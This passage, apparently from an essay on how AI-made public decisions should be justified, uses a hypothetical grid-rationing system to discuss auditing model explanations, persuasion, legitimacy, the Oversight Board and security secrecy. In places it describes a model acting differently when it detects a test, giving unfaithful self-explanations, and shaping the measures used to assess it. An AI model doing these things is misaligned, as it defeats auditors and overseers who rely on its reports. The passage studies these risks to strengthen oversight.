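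Rewards can also encourage honesty. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) rewards a model for mentioning a factor if and only if that factor changed its decision. The reward then depends on a check of the model's behaviour, not on what readers think of the text.

### The Federal Reserve after 1993

People also change what they say when they expect the public to read it, as an episode at the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, shows. Staff had taped meetings of its Federal Open Market Committee, which sets monetary policy, since the 1970s to help prepare the minutes. Members believed the tapes were erased afterwards. In October 1993, under pressure from politicians, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, discovered and revealed that staff had transcribed the tapes first and kept the transcripts. The Federal Reserve agreed to publish the old transcripts and soon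 decided to publish future ones after five years. Researchers could therefore compare what members said when they thought no outsider would read it with what they said once they knew the public would.

Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", because members would no longer test half-formed ideas on one another. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) found evidence for part of this warning, that members became less inclined to voice disagreement with the chairman. In a VoxEU column, they add that off-the-cuff remarks and interruptions were common before 1993, and that prepared statements became more common afterwards.

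Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software to measure which topics each member discussed and how. They too found that meetings became more scripted and less interactive. But the economy also changed after 1993, which could have altered the discussion, so they compared newer members with experienced ones, who faced the same economy but had less need to prove themselves.

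The newer members prepared more. In the discussion of the economy, which members could prepare for, they began to use more figures and cover more topics, relative to their experienced colleagues. In the less scripted policy debate that followed, they interrupted less, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language. Hansen and colleagues also measured influence by whether other members later took up a speaker's topics. By this measure, the newer members became more influential, particularly with Greenspan, which suggests that their statements contained more information. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity.

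If the four governments published transcripts of the meetings where officials choose the rationing goal, the officials would probably prepare better, but the one official with doubts about Dessa might keep quiet. The Federal Reserve's five-year delay in publishing its transcripts did not prevent such effects. Officials could also settle the matter privately beforehand and read out agreed positions in the meeting.

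The comparison with a language model is looser because a model has no career to protect. Any pressure on its reasons must come from training or from the operator's choice of model, and there is less reason to expect it to prepare better when the public is watching. Still, publicity can distort the reasons that both humans and models put on the record, as the double-standard objection implies.

### A good defence for any decision

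False reasons may be convincing, so readers may fail to recognise them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives grounds for this concern. It reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, that compared AI systems with human persuaders. In the experiments on attitudes, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, then rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They had prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000.

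| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

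The AI seems to have won by giving more information. It averaged 294 words a message and about 37 checkable claims a conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it made about 12 claims and only tied with the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

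Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The findings may also not apply to a notice on the operator's website, because the participants had volunteered for online studies and the AI could answer every objection in conversation. But a ration lasts one day, so the operator may only need a defence that convinces people for a week.

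How much a convincing defence tells a reader depends on how often the same author could have convinced her of something false. In terms of odds:

odds that the decision is right, once convinced = odds beforehand × (chance of being convinced if it is right ÷ chance of being convinced if it is wrong)

Suppose a Dessan starts with even odds that the ration is right. A human official would convince her 60 per cent of the time when it is right and 30 per cent when it is wrong. If he convinces her, the odds double, and she should be 67 per cent confident in the ration. An AI would convince her 90 per cent of the time when the ration is right and 80 per cent when it is wrong. If it convinces her, she should be only 53 per cent confident. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a more persuasive author can provide weaker evidence.

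Dessa's government could check for this by having the same model write equally long defences of the two rejected plans, the capped plan and the equal cut. If readers find all three defences convincing, their approval of the chosen plan means little. Limiting the length might also help, since the AI lost its advantage when it had to write short messages slowly, but too strict a limit would cut out evidence an expert needs.

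### Changing a reason and running it again

A better way to check reasons is to change a factor and see whether the decision changes. An auditor can test counterfactual explanations this way, as well as statements of reasons that name the factors behind the decision.

Suppose the model cuts Dessa by 6 gigawatts and cites the treaty. An auditor could test the explanation as follows:

1. Save the exact version of the model, its settings and everything it read that evening.
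2. Run the decision 20 times without changing anything, because a language model can give different results for the same input. Dessa gets the 6-gigawatt cut in 19 runs.
3. Write down what should happen if the explanation is true. Without the treaty, the large cut should become much rarer.
4. Remove the treaty, leave everything else alone, and run the decision another 20 times. Dessa gets the large cut in 18 runs, so the treaty seems to have made little difference.
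5. Restore the treaty and remove something the explanation didn't mention, such as an email in which an Arvian minister asks the operator to protect a car factory. Dessa now gets the large cut in only 4 runs, so the email mattered and the explanation left it out.

Each run should start in a fresh session. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) warns that still being able to see its earlier decision may bias a model. The paper found that models' counterfactual explanations of their own decisions were unreliable.

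An auditor who repeats the test on many decisions can summarise the results in one number. For each test, let I be 1 if changing the factor changed the decision and 0 if it didn't, and let M be 1 if the explanation mentioned the factor and 0 if it didn't. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* describes a published measure that is simply the correlation between I and M. Suppose 100 tests come out like this:

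| | Explanation mentioned the factor | Explanation did not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Factor changed the decision | 30 | 20 |
| Factor did not change it | 10 | 40 |

The correlation is (30 × 40 − 20 × 10) ÷ √(50 × 50 × 40 × 60), or about 0.41, where 1 is perfect. The measure counts both omissions and false reasons as errors. A model can't score well by listing every factor every time, because whether it lists a factor would then never vary.

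The test can miss real influences. If the treaty and the email would each have been enough to produce the large cut, removing only one changes nothing, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Removing both would reveal this, but with more possible influences there are soon too many combinations to test. The test also can't find an influence that nobody thinks to change, such as the minister's email if the auditor has never seen it.

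This test can also raise false alarms. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that removing a comma can change a model's output. An auditor should therefore also make some irrelevant edits and see how often they change the ration. Some changes also produce cases that make no sense, such as a Dessa with heavy industry but no factory workers, and the model's response to them may be weak evidence about the real decision.

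Even a perfect score would show only that the explanation matches the model's behaviour in the cases tested. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* repeats two other researchers' remark that such tests measure whether outputs are consistent, not how the model works inside. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test could pass and then act on other factors in normal use. The test also can't show that a reason is a good one, since the model might faithfully report that it cut Dessa's power because Dessa is weak.

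Imperfect explanations can still be useful. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations made people better at predicting what a model would do in an altered case, although the benefit varied with how the researchers altered the case. The hospital manager buying diesel may care more about predicting the next ration well than about having a complete account of the last one.

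These tests are impossible if the operator has deleted the model. Developers replace models often, and a complaint about a winter ration may not reach an auditor until summer. A law that relied on these tests would therefore have to make the operator keep the version of the model that made each major decision and the files it read.

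## Justifying decisions to a global public

An auditor may be able to establish what really produced the ration, but the law must still define who is entitled to hear it. Lazar thinks the operator answers first to the political community it governs. That community is easy to identify when all four governments have agreed to the rationing system. Suppose instead that Dessa's parliament had rejected the system and the other three countries had gone ahead. Because all four countries share one grid and the operator controls the switches, Dessans would lose 60 per cent of their power under an arrangement they never accepted.

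### Those who authorise and those who are affected

On one view, the powerful owe reasons to the people who gave them their power. In *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction Between 'Governance of AI'* (2023), the political theorists Erman and Furendal describe how that power reaches an institution through a "chain of legitimacy". Citizens authorise a parliament by electing it. The parliament sets the main goals and delegates narrower tasks to bodies such as a welfare agency, which can delegate in turn. The EU and Microsoft have published rather similar principles for AI, and Microsoft's may prove more influential, but only the EU's can be traced back to voters.

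On this account, an AI system could perhaps be a mandated body but could never replace the parliament, because the people bound by the rules should decide together what the rules are for. Erman and Furendal consider the objection that voters could authorise an AI to decide for them, as they authorise members of parliament. They reply that this assumes someone has already set the agenda. The rationing system could therefore calculate the cuts, but people would have to choose between protecting output and protecting heating.

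Arvian voters authorise the operator through parliament and the grid agreement, but Dessa has no such chain of authorisation. If the operator owed reasons only to those who authorised it, it would have to explain itself to Arvians, who kept their heating, and could ignore Dessans. A defender of this view might reply that Dessans' more basic complaint is that the operator has no right to ration their power at all, and that no explanation would give it one. Erman and Furendal would demand more of the operator. They think those affected by a decision should be able to take part in making it as equals, so excluding Dessa would make the whole arrangement less legitimate.

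The rival view, the all-affected principle, starts from the people whose interests are at stake. It puts Dessans first, but it is hard to say who else it includes. If Dessa's hospitals buy up diesel, a taxi driver in a fifth country pays more for fuel. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that we can't know whom a decision will affect until we know the options, and the options depend on who is deciding. He concluded that the principle tends to include everyone who might be affected. Erman and Furendal (2025), in *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, accept something close to this for AI in general. They argue that AI affects everyone, so it should arguably be under democratic control.

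In *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy*, Macdonald distinguishes two readings of the principle, as an ethical instruction to powerful people about whose interests to consider and as a rule for distributing power within institutions. She defends the second. A duty to give reasons falls between the two. An operator can consider Dessa's interests in private, but it shares power only if Dessa gets a vote on the goal. If the operator must publish its reasons, Dessa still has no vote but can use those reasons in negotiations, in court or in the press.

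The operator could owe everyone a justification, but not the same one. Arvians need to know whether it kept to the mandate they gave it, while Dessans need to know why the loss fell on them and how to challenge the decision. The published rule is probably enough for the taxi driver, who can still buy fuel and hasn't been ordered to do anything.

### Reasons across deep disagreement

Rawls designed his idea of public reason for citizens of one democracy. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he extended it to relations between peoples, including some undemocratic ones that he considered "decent". Critics objected that this left out individuals. Under his approach, a village in Dessa might have no complaint that counted if Dessa's government accepted the ration.

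The political philosopher Joshua Cohen hoped to base a global public reason on human rights that people could endorse from within different religious and ethical traditions. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 is an only partly encouraging precedent. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in the discussions around it, liked to say that people of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, on condition that nobody asked them why. A duty to justify decisions requires giving the kind of reasons that this agreement left out.

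Some philosophers think a public justification needs one reason that everybody shares. Others think each person needs only a sufficient reason of their own. This second standard, known as convergence, is much easier to meet across the world. An operator could tell Arvians that the ration protects jobs and tell a religious community in Dessa that it honours a duty to help neighbours. But a persuasive AI could write a different defence for every household, and most of the reasons it gave would have played no part in the decision. A law that allowed tailored reasons should at least make the operator publish all of them in one place, so that Dessans can read what the operator told Arvians.

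Bostrom and colleagues avoid the need for shared values in another way. They look for policy changes that people with different values would all favour once superintelligent AI changed their circumstances, whatever weight each had given to, say, equality beforehand. They leave out patterns that nobody would want as general advice. For example, if A and B each have more reason than usual to harm the other, "attack each other more" fits both their positions, but neither would benefit if both followed it.

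The same method might produce a cap on how much power any country can lose. Before the winter, an Arvian who cares about output and a Dessan who cares about heating could both want a cap, since a pipeline failure might hurt either country. During the shortage, Arvians know that they gain from having no cap. So people who disagree about values may find it easier to justify a rule to one another before they know who will lose from it.

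Abiri is sceptical of universal principles for AI. He argues that authority gets its legitimacy from the shared meanings and experience of a particular community. He says a system built on statistical abstraction lacks these, and he calls this the "political community deficit". If he is right, even an excellent justification addressed to the whole world would not give the operator authority over Dessa. It could still help Dessans show that the operator had made a mistake.

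### Reasons that nobody can follow

So far the disagreement has been about values, and everyone could understand the reasons given. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of legitimacy have always taken this understanding for granted, because they assume what he calls cognitive comparability, a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those who are governed. Rost, who heads an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, asks what happens to these theories when that similarity is missing.

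He imagines an AI system that far exceeds any human institution across many areas of government. Its mandate covers one limited field, humans can suspend or dissolve it, and they must renew its authority periodically. He also assumes that it at least tries to do its job, so none of the problems he finds depend on the AI being hostile. He then applies six tests, each of which he considers necessary.

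| Dimension | What the governed need | Result for the imagined system |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Grounds for its authority that they can assess | Fails; needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Real power to contest and control it | Fails; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Enforceable limits that leave other decisions to lower levels | Fails; better institutions might help |
| Institutional resilience | A government that still works if the system breaks down | Fails; better institutions might help |
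| Accountability | Access to its reasoning, answers, and sanctions | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | The ability to correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |

Subsidiarity fails because governments have a reason to give more control to a system that works well. If the system rations electricity well, the governments may add gas next year and water the year after, each time by a proper vote. Rost thinks limits enforced by independent reviewers could help, but existing safeguards are weak. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected to a proposed EU law on collective action by workers, enough to force the European Commission to review it. The Commission withdrew the proposal but said it had done so for lack of support among the member governments, not because it accepted the objections. Resilience fails because everything depends on one system. Having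 several systems check one another might remedy this.

In discussing legitimacy, Rost distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. Reasoning is opaque if people lack the tools to inspect it, which better tools might fix. It is incomprehensible if people could inspect all of it and still not follow it. A diligent reader can follow a judge's 200-page opinion because she and the judge think in broadly the same way. She could not follow the reasoning of the system Rost imagines, so she could not tell whether reasonable people could accept its justifications.

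The idea of non-domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. The usual remedy is to reform the institution or replace the officials. Rost argues that when the domination comes from the gap in ability itself, there is nothing to reform and no one to replace. He doesn't claim to know what control would mean in that case, so he asks for new theory.

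He also argues that safeguards which normally back each other up would fail together. A central bank may be vague about its reasoning, but legislators with economists on their staff can still question its governors and eventually replace them. With the imagined AI system, inspecting, questioning and sanctioning all depend on being able to judge its work, so overseers who lost that ability would lose all three safeguards.

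Rost anticipates the complaint that he has rigged the result by applying democratic standards to something defined as beyond human understanding. He answers that his tests don't fail everything, since existing institutions get mixed results. This only partly meets the complaint. He calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer judge the system well enough for the safeguards to work, so the safeguards fail beyond that point by definition. Whether any actual system has reached that point, and for which decisions, remains open.

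Checking an answer can also be easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 and 97 do. Similarly, the rationing system might use methods nobody can follow to find a way of running the grid that delivers 53 gigawatts instead of 51, and engineers could confirm the result on the meters. Rost replies, in effect, that a system confined to reasoning humans can follow would lose its advantage. But the system could still search using methods humans can't follow, then justify the result with reasoning they can.

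That won't always be possible. If the system rejected a cap on Dessa's losses because it predicted that a chain of thousands of small effects would lead to a banking crisis in Corva five years later, any short version of the argument might be inaccurate. Rost's problem is most serious for decisions of that kind.

### A good record in place of reasons

The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do better than relying on their own judgement would. He did not require them to understand its reasoning. On this view, Dessans could accept the rationing system because it kept more hospitals running than the quarrelling governments had. Rost considers this the most promising way to make AI legitimate, but only where people can judge the system's record for themselves against a believable alternative.

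A clean record is weaker evidence about rare disasters than it looks. Suppose the system has run for 1,000 evenings without a catastrophe. If it had a 0.3 per cent chance of causing one each evening, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance of such a run:

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

At that rate the system would cause about one catastrophe a year, so nearly three years without one are not enough to comfortably rule that rate out. The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. If engineers retrain it, some of the old record no longer counts.

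A system's decisions can also change the facts people use to judge it. After several winters of heavy cuts, factories might leave Dessa. The estimate that Dessa loses little output would then look more accurate each year, and the cuts could grow. Rost adds that a very capable system might anticipate and shape the measures people use to assess it, and might be the only party able to tell whether those measures still capture what people care about.

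Averages cause problems even with systems much simpler than a powerful AI. A grid operator could report the smallest total loss of output in the grid's history and leave out that one country, Dessa, bore most of the cuts, so Dessa should insist on a separate record for each country. Even an excellent record for every country may not settle who should be in charge. David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone has a right to rule because they know more.

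### Experts, opponents and other machines

People seldom check complicated reasons themselves, relying instead on journalists, opposition parties and scientists. Most people trust a bridge without checking the engineering, and it would be odd to demand more of Dessans. *Rational Opacity*, a United Nations University article by Tshilidzi Marwala from May 2026, suggests that people could rely on machines in the same way, because an AI powerful enough to make important decisions is powerful enough to scrutinise them. Marwala wants governments to spread access to such tools, because otherwise only those who control the systems will understand them.

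An opponent may be a better checker than a neutral expert, since it has a motive to keep looking. Dessa's government could give the operator's justification to an AI of its own, let the two systems argue, and ask a human panel to decide. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested a version of this in 2024. Two language models argued for different answers to questions about a story that only they could read, and could quote verified passages from it. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. However, these questions had known answers in a text, unlike most disputes about rationing.

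Adding checkers helps much less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose three AI systems each miss a serious error 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 per cent of cases. If they learned from the same data and share the same blind spots, the figure could be as high as 20 per cent. Rost worries that safeguards could fail together in this way, although he grants that several systems with different goals might do better than his single system.

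Dessans who rely on a checker must again judge a track record, this time the checker's. That is easier because a regulator could insert fifty known errors into old justifications and count how many each checker finds. The regulator can't score a real ration this way, since nobody knows the correct answer.

### Rights that cross borders

The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 environmental treaty whose parties are mostly in Europe and Central Asia, already gives people rights against governments they did not elect. Anyone may ask a public authority for environmental information without saying why. For listed projects, such as large power stations and long high-voltage lines, the public concerned may take part while the options are still open. The authority must then take their comments into account and publish its decision with reasons.

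The Convention forbids discrimination by citizenship or residence, so a Dessan could use these rights over a new power line in Arvia, but the daily ration isn't on the Convention's list of projects. People can also complain to a compliance committee, but it is not a court, and its findings work mainly through political pressure on the government concerned.

International organisations, networks of officials and private standard-setters make a great deal of regulation that no single parliament controls. In 2005, the legal scholars Benedict Kingsbury, Nico Krisch and Richard Stewart described these bodies as taking on duties familiar from national law: to be transparent, let people participate, give reasons and allow review. They called this wider pattern global administrative law.

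A trade dispute over shrimp shows how a duty to give reasons can extend to outsiders. The United States barred shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the appeals body of the World Trade Organization accepted the aim but faulted the procedure, partly because American officials gave rejected countries no hearing, no written reasons and no appeal. The US government therefore owed reasons to countries whose people had never authorised it. It owed those reasons only to their governments, however, so a fisherman who lost his income had no claim of his own.

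The United Nations has created two bodies for AI, neither of which can require anyone to give reasons. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of forty experts, who are to report once a year without prescribing policy, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for states and other interested parties. It scheduled the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. In February 2026 it appointed the experts over American objections. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI. Erman and Furendal (2026), in *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy*, complain that debate about global AI governance has focused on ethical principles and largely neglected who should have a say.

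### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, part of the company's system of self-regulation, is the closest thing to a body that gives reasons to a worldwide public. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and relies heavily on automated systems to moderate them. Users who disagree with a decision about a post can appeal to the Board, an independent body that Meta funds through a trust. The Board publishes its reasons, and Meta must carry out its rulings on individual posts.

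The Board includes its members' disagreements in the reasons it gives. TecnoAndroid's *Meta deve rimuovere il deepfake, l'Oversight Board ribalta la scelta* describes a 2026 case about a fake video in which a Scottish councillor appeared to accuse refugees of sexual violence. Meta had left the video up, partly because few people had seen it and it might be satire. A majority of the Board judged it an attack on refugees as a group and ordered Meta to remove it. A minority thought the video attacked the opinions it attributed to the councillor, and wanted a higher bar for removing political speech. A reader who rejects the decision can still see what it depended on, which may be as much as one can expect from a justification addressed to people with very different values.

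Meta's Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Thirty-one of those, nearly half, were summary decisions, which the Board writes when Meta changes its original decision after the Board has picked the case. According to *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, a contestable system must respond to public challenges as well as permit them, but the Board issues decisions on very few of the appeals it receives.

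Access is uneven as well. The United States and Canada accounted for 33 per cent of the appeals and Europe for 25 per cent, while Central and South Asia, which includes India, accounted for 7 per cent and sub-Saharan Africa for 3 per cent. The Board's report doesn't break appeals down by language. Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes between six social media platforms and people in the EU, which has 24 official languages. It accepts content in most languages spoken there, but people must fill in its forms in one of seven, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

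Appeals Centre Europe handles more cases than the Board. Its *Transparency Report* (2025) counts nearly 10,000 disputes and more than 1,500 decisions in the Centre's first ten months or so. Over three-quarters of those decisions went against the platform, but this may be partly because platforms often withhold the content the Centre needs for an independent review.

The Board also makes general recommendations. According to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more*, Meta has to respond to these but need not adopt them. The Oversight Board had made 317 by the time of its report and says that Meta has implemented, is working on or already does 74 per cent of them. Published information showed that Meta had fully implemented only 60, or 19 per cent, and partially implemented another 47. The 74 per cent also includes work that Meta reported but published no evidence for.

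Meta's published rules also don't always match the ones its moderators use. NDTV Profit's *Fix 'Creepshot' Guidelines For Advocacy, Oversight Board Tells Meta* reports that the Board found such gaps in 2026 when it reviewed the removal of two videos, from India and Brazil, posted to draw attention to sexual harassment on buses. For most of its existence the Board dealt with posts, although losing an account is usually worse. It began its first review of how Meta disables accounts only in the second half of 2025, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026).

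Erman and Furendal argue in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* that tech companies can strengthen transparency and accountability but lack the kind of authority needed to make AI governance democratic. The October 2026 election campaigns in the United States and Brazil support their argument. According to The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026), Meta apologised after its automated systems took down an American protest group's account, which it blamed on an unusually high rate of activity. In Brazil, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of suppressing his posts before the run-off. Meta denied favouring either side and said technical errors had deactivated some of his advertisements. The Board found "recurrent enforcement failures" in both countries and repeated an earlier call for Meta to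 keep its promises. The day before, Brazil's top electoral court had given the company 24 hours to prove it was treating the two candidates equally.

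## Security: what must stay secret, and for how long

A public justification also reaches saboteurs, companies that want to cheat the rationing rule, and power traders who want to know how desperate the operator is, so the operator will have to withhold some information. What it should withhold, and for how long, depends on how publishing the information would cause harm.

If Arvian factory owners learn how the system estimates output, they can game the rule by exaggerating theirs and keep more electricity. Saboteurs care more about plans, such as where the guards will be tomorrow night. Disclosure can also weaken the operator's negotiating position, since a seller of emergency power who learns that the operator would pay up to 200 euros a megawatt-hour won't accept 120. Sometimes the reason for a decision is itself dangerous to reveal. The operator may protect one substation above all others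 because losing it would black out three countries, and it can't say so without telling saboteurs where to strike.

| Harm | What the operator might withhold | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | How it estimates each factory's output | It switches to figures that nobody can fake |
| Revealed plans | Where the guards will be | The guards have moved on |
| Weaker bargaining | The highest price it would pay | The seller has signed, or longer if the two will bargain again |
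| Dangerous knowledge | Which substation matters most | Engineers fix the weakness, if they can |

A law with one broad exemption for "security" would let the operator keep all of this secret indefinitely. The law could instead require the operator to name the harm it fears and the event that will end the secrecy. The operator would then have to reveal its price limit soon after most deals, and only the weak substation might stay secret for years.

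### Whether secrecy prevents gaming

Openness has a downside when people can adapt to a rule. *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2016) defines this downside as the designer's losses when users can see the algorithm and exploit it, divided by the designer's losses when users can't see it.

But people also try to game rules they can't see. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies cases such as credit scoring, where applicants have to guess what the lender wants. It defines the "price of opacity" as the extra prediction error that results from hiding a rule designed to withstand gaming. It also gives a condition under which hiding the rule does add error, so that the lender does better to publish it.

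Keeping a rule secret can backfire, because publishing it lets the designer predict how people will respond. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) studies rules that involve random choices and finds that hiding those choices helps against a pure adversary, but revealing them helps when people's interests partly match the designer's. Two of its methods occasionally accept everyone, which encourages people to describe themselves truthfully.

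*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models people who can't see the current rule and so respond to a weighted average of past rules. Hiding the current rule can multiply the worst-case limit on the designer's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weights. If γ is 0.9, the limit is ten times higher, though real lenders may do much better than the worst case.

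An operator that wants to keep its rationing rule secret should have to show that secrecy reduces gaming, which doesn't include responses such as a hospital manager buying diesel after reading the rule. The operator could often publish the rule and take output figures from tax records instead.

### One patrol and two substations

Security rules also differ from their results. Suppose one patrol can guard either substation A or substation B each night, and an attacker strikes one of them. He gains nothing if the patrol is there. The operator loses exactly what he gains, which makes this a zero-sum game:

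| | He attacks A | He attacks B |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol at A | 0 | 1 |
| Patrol at B | 3 | 0 |

Each night the operator chooses at random and guards A with probability p. The attacker can expect:

gain from attacking A = 3 × (1 − p)

gain from attacking B = 1 × p

If the operator guards A 75 per cent of the time, the attacker can expect 0.75 from attacking either target. If it guarded A 90 per cent of the time, he would attack B and expect 0.9. At 60 per cent, he would attack A and expect 1.2. Guarding A 75 per cent of the time is therefore the best rule against an attacker who knows the rule, so the operator could publish it.

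Hiding the rule would help only against an attacker who guesses badly. A competent attacker can also choose at random, attacking A a quarter of the time and B the rest, which gives him an expected gain of 0.75 wherever the patrol goes.

Publishing each night's posting in advance is another matter. Under the same rule, the attacker would strike whichever site was empty. He would gain 1 on the nights when the patrol was at A and 3 on the others:

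0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5

The expected loss doubles. Choosing at random no longer helps, and the operator's best option is to guard A every night and lose 1 at B.

The operator can therefore publish the rule and defend it, as long as it hides each night's posting until the night is over. Publishing the rule could even make the grid safer. Suppose the operator forgot about a hospital that depends on B, and an attack on B would actually do 3 units of damage. The 75 per cent rule leaves B unguarded on three nights out of four, so the attacker would choose B, with an expected loss of 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 units. Residents who read the rule could point out the mistake, and the operator could then reduce the expected loss to 1.5 units by guarding each site half the time.

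Security forces have used this kind of reasoning. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that plans police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport and another that assigns air marshals to flights. Both assume that attackers study the random rule before they act. In a zero-sum game, the best rule is the same whether or not they do. The real cases aren't zero-sum, since a terrorist may value publicity that does the defender little harm. But Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the best rule against an attacker who has studied it is often still a sound choice against one who hasn't.

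The result can fail if the attacker hits several targets at once, or if the defender can't freely divide up a patrol's schedule, as when an air marshal who flies out has to fly back. The best rule against an attacker who has read it may then be the wrong one against an attacker who hasn't, and the defender has to guess which kind she faces. In the experiments, scheduling constraints almost never caused this problem, but simultaneous attacks caused it fairly often.

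Even then, publishing a rule doesn't have to hurt the defender. Korzhyk and colleagues note that, leaving ties aside, a defender who commits to the best public rule does at least as well as in any equilibrium where both sides move unseen. She could always announce the rule she would have followed in secret. In one of their small games, her payoff is 1 if she moves unseen and 2.5 if she publicly commits to choosing between her two options with equal probability.

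All this assumes that the attacker already knows what each target is worth. If he doesn't, he may be able to infer it from the rule. The patrol guards A three times as often as B, so he can infer that A is worth three times as much. That doesn't help him against the patrol, but it could help him choose a target for a cyberattack, which no patrol would stop.

The night's posting may also be hard to hide. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) considers attackers who learn part of the actual posting by watching a target or from an insider. With one patrol and two sites, an attacker who can see whether A is guarded also knows whether B is, so the expected loss under the 75 per cent rule is 1.5 again.

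### Publishing later, or publishing less

The operator could publish each posting the next morning. If it chooses randomly and independently each night, past postings don't help anyone predict tonight's, and outsiders can use them to check the rule. Over 100 nights the patrol should be at A about 75 times, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.75 × 0.25), or about 4.3. A count of 60 would be strong evidence that the operator wasn't following its rule. A record that fits the rule also makes attackers believe it. As *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) explains, a defender who has to choose every day can build a reputation for choosing in a particular way.

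The delay protects the operator only if the patrol's locations follow no pattern. If the patrol never spends two nights in a row at B, anyone who reads that it was there last night knows it will be at A tonight.

The record also cannot justify what happened on a single night. If saboteurs hit B while the patrol was at A, B's residents can learn only that the random draw sent it there, so any justification has to come from the rule. They may suspect that a commander wanted to protect a friend's warehouse near A and invented the draw afterwards. The operator could guard against this by giving an auditor a sealed copy of each draw before nightfall.

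Governments usually delay publication by a fixed number of years. Britain has been moving from 30 years to 20 for most of its public records, and American agencies generally have to declassify historically valuable records after 25 years, with exceptions in both countries. Such delays suit historians, but Dessans who lost their heating because the operator misjudged a threat would want to know about the mistake before the following winter.

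A summary can appear at once. The operator might say that it guards some substations more heavily because hospitals depend on them, without naming the substations. Some American laws similarly let AI developers black out parts of the safety documents they publish. But whoever writes a summary can leave out mistakes along with secrets, so someone independent should compare it with the full text.

### Explaining secrets to representatives

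Lazar accepts that businesses could easily game a search engine if they knew how it worked. He argues that this is mainly a reason not to explain the system to the people it makes decisions about, because they could exploit the explanation. He says the system can be explained to the political community's representatives instead.

An army that uses AI can keep its reasons from the enemy, but Lazar thinks it must still explain its decisions, in a secure setting, to the elected representatives who oversee it. He says the demand for an explanation is "by no means weaker" in this case.

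For the electricity grid, this could mean a small committee of members from all four parliaments. If Dessa had no seat on it, Dessans would have to rely on representatives whose voters benefited from the ration.

Oversight committees also depend on what officials tell them. In 2014, the US Senate's intelligence committee concluded that the CIA had for years given inaccurate information about its interrogation of terrorism suspects, though the agency disputed parts of this. The committee's investigators had gone through millions of pages of internal records instead of relying on briefings. A committee overseeing the grid would need a similar right to see the operator's files. The Senate committee published a summary of about 500 pages and kept its full report, of more than 6,700 pages, secret.

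### Closed hearings and the gist of the case

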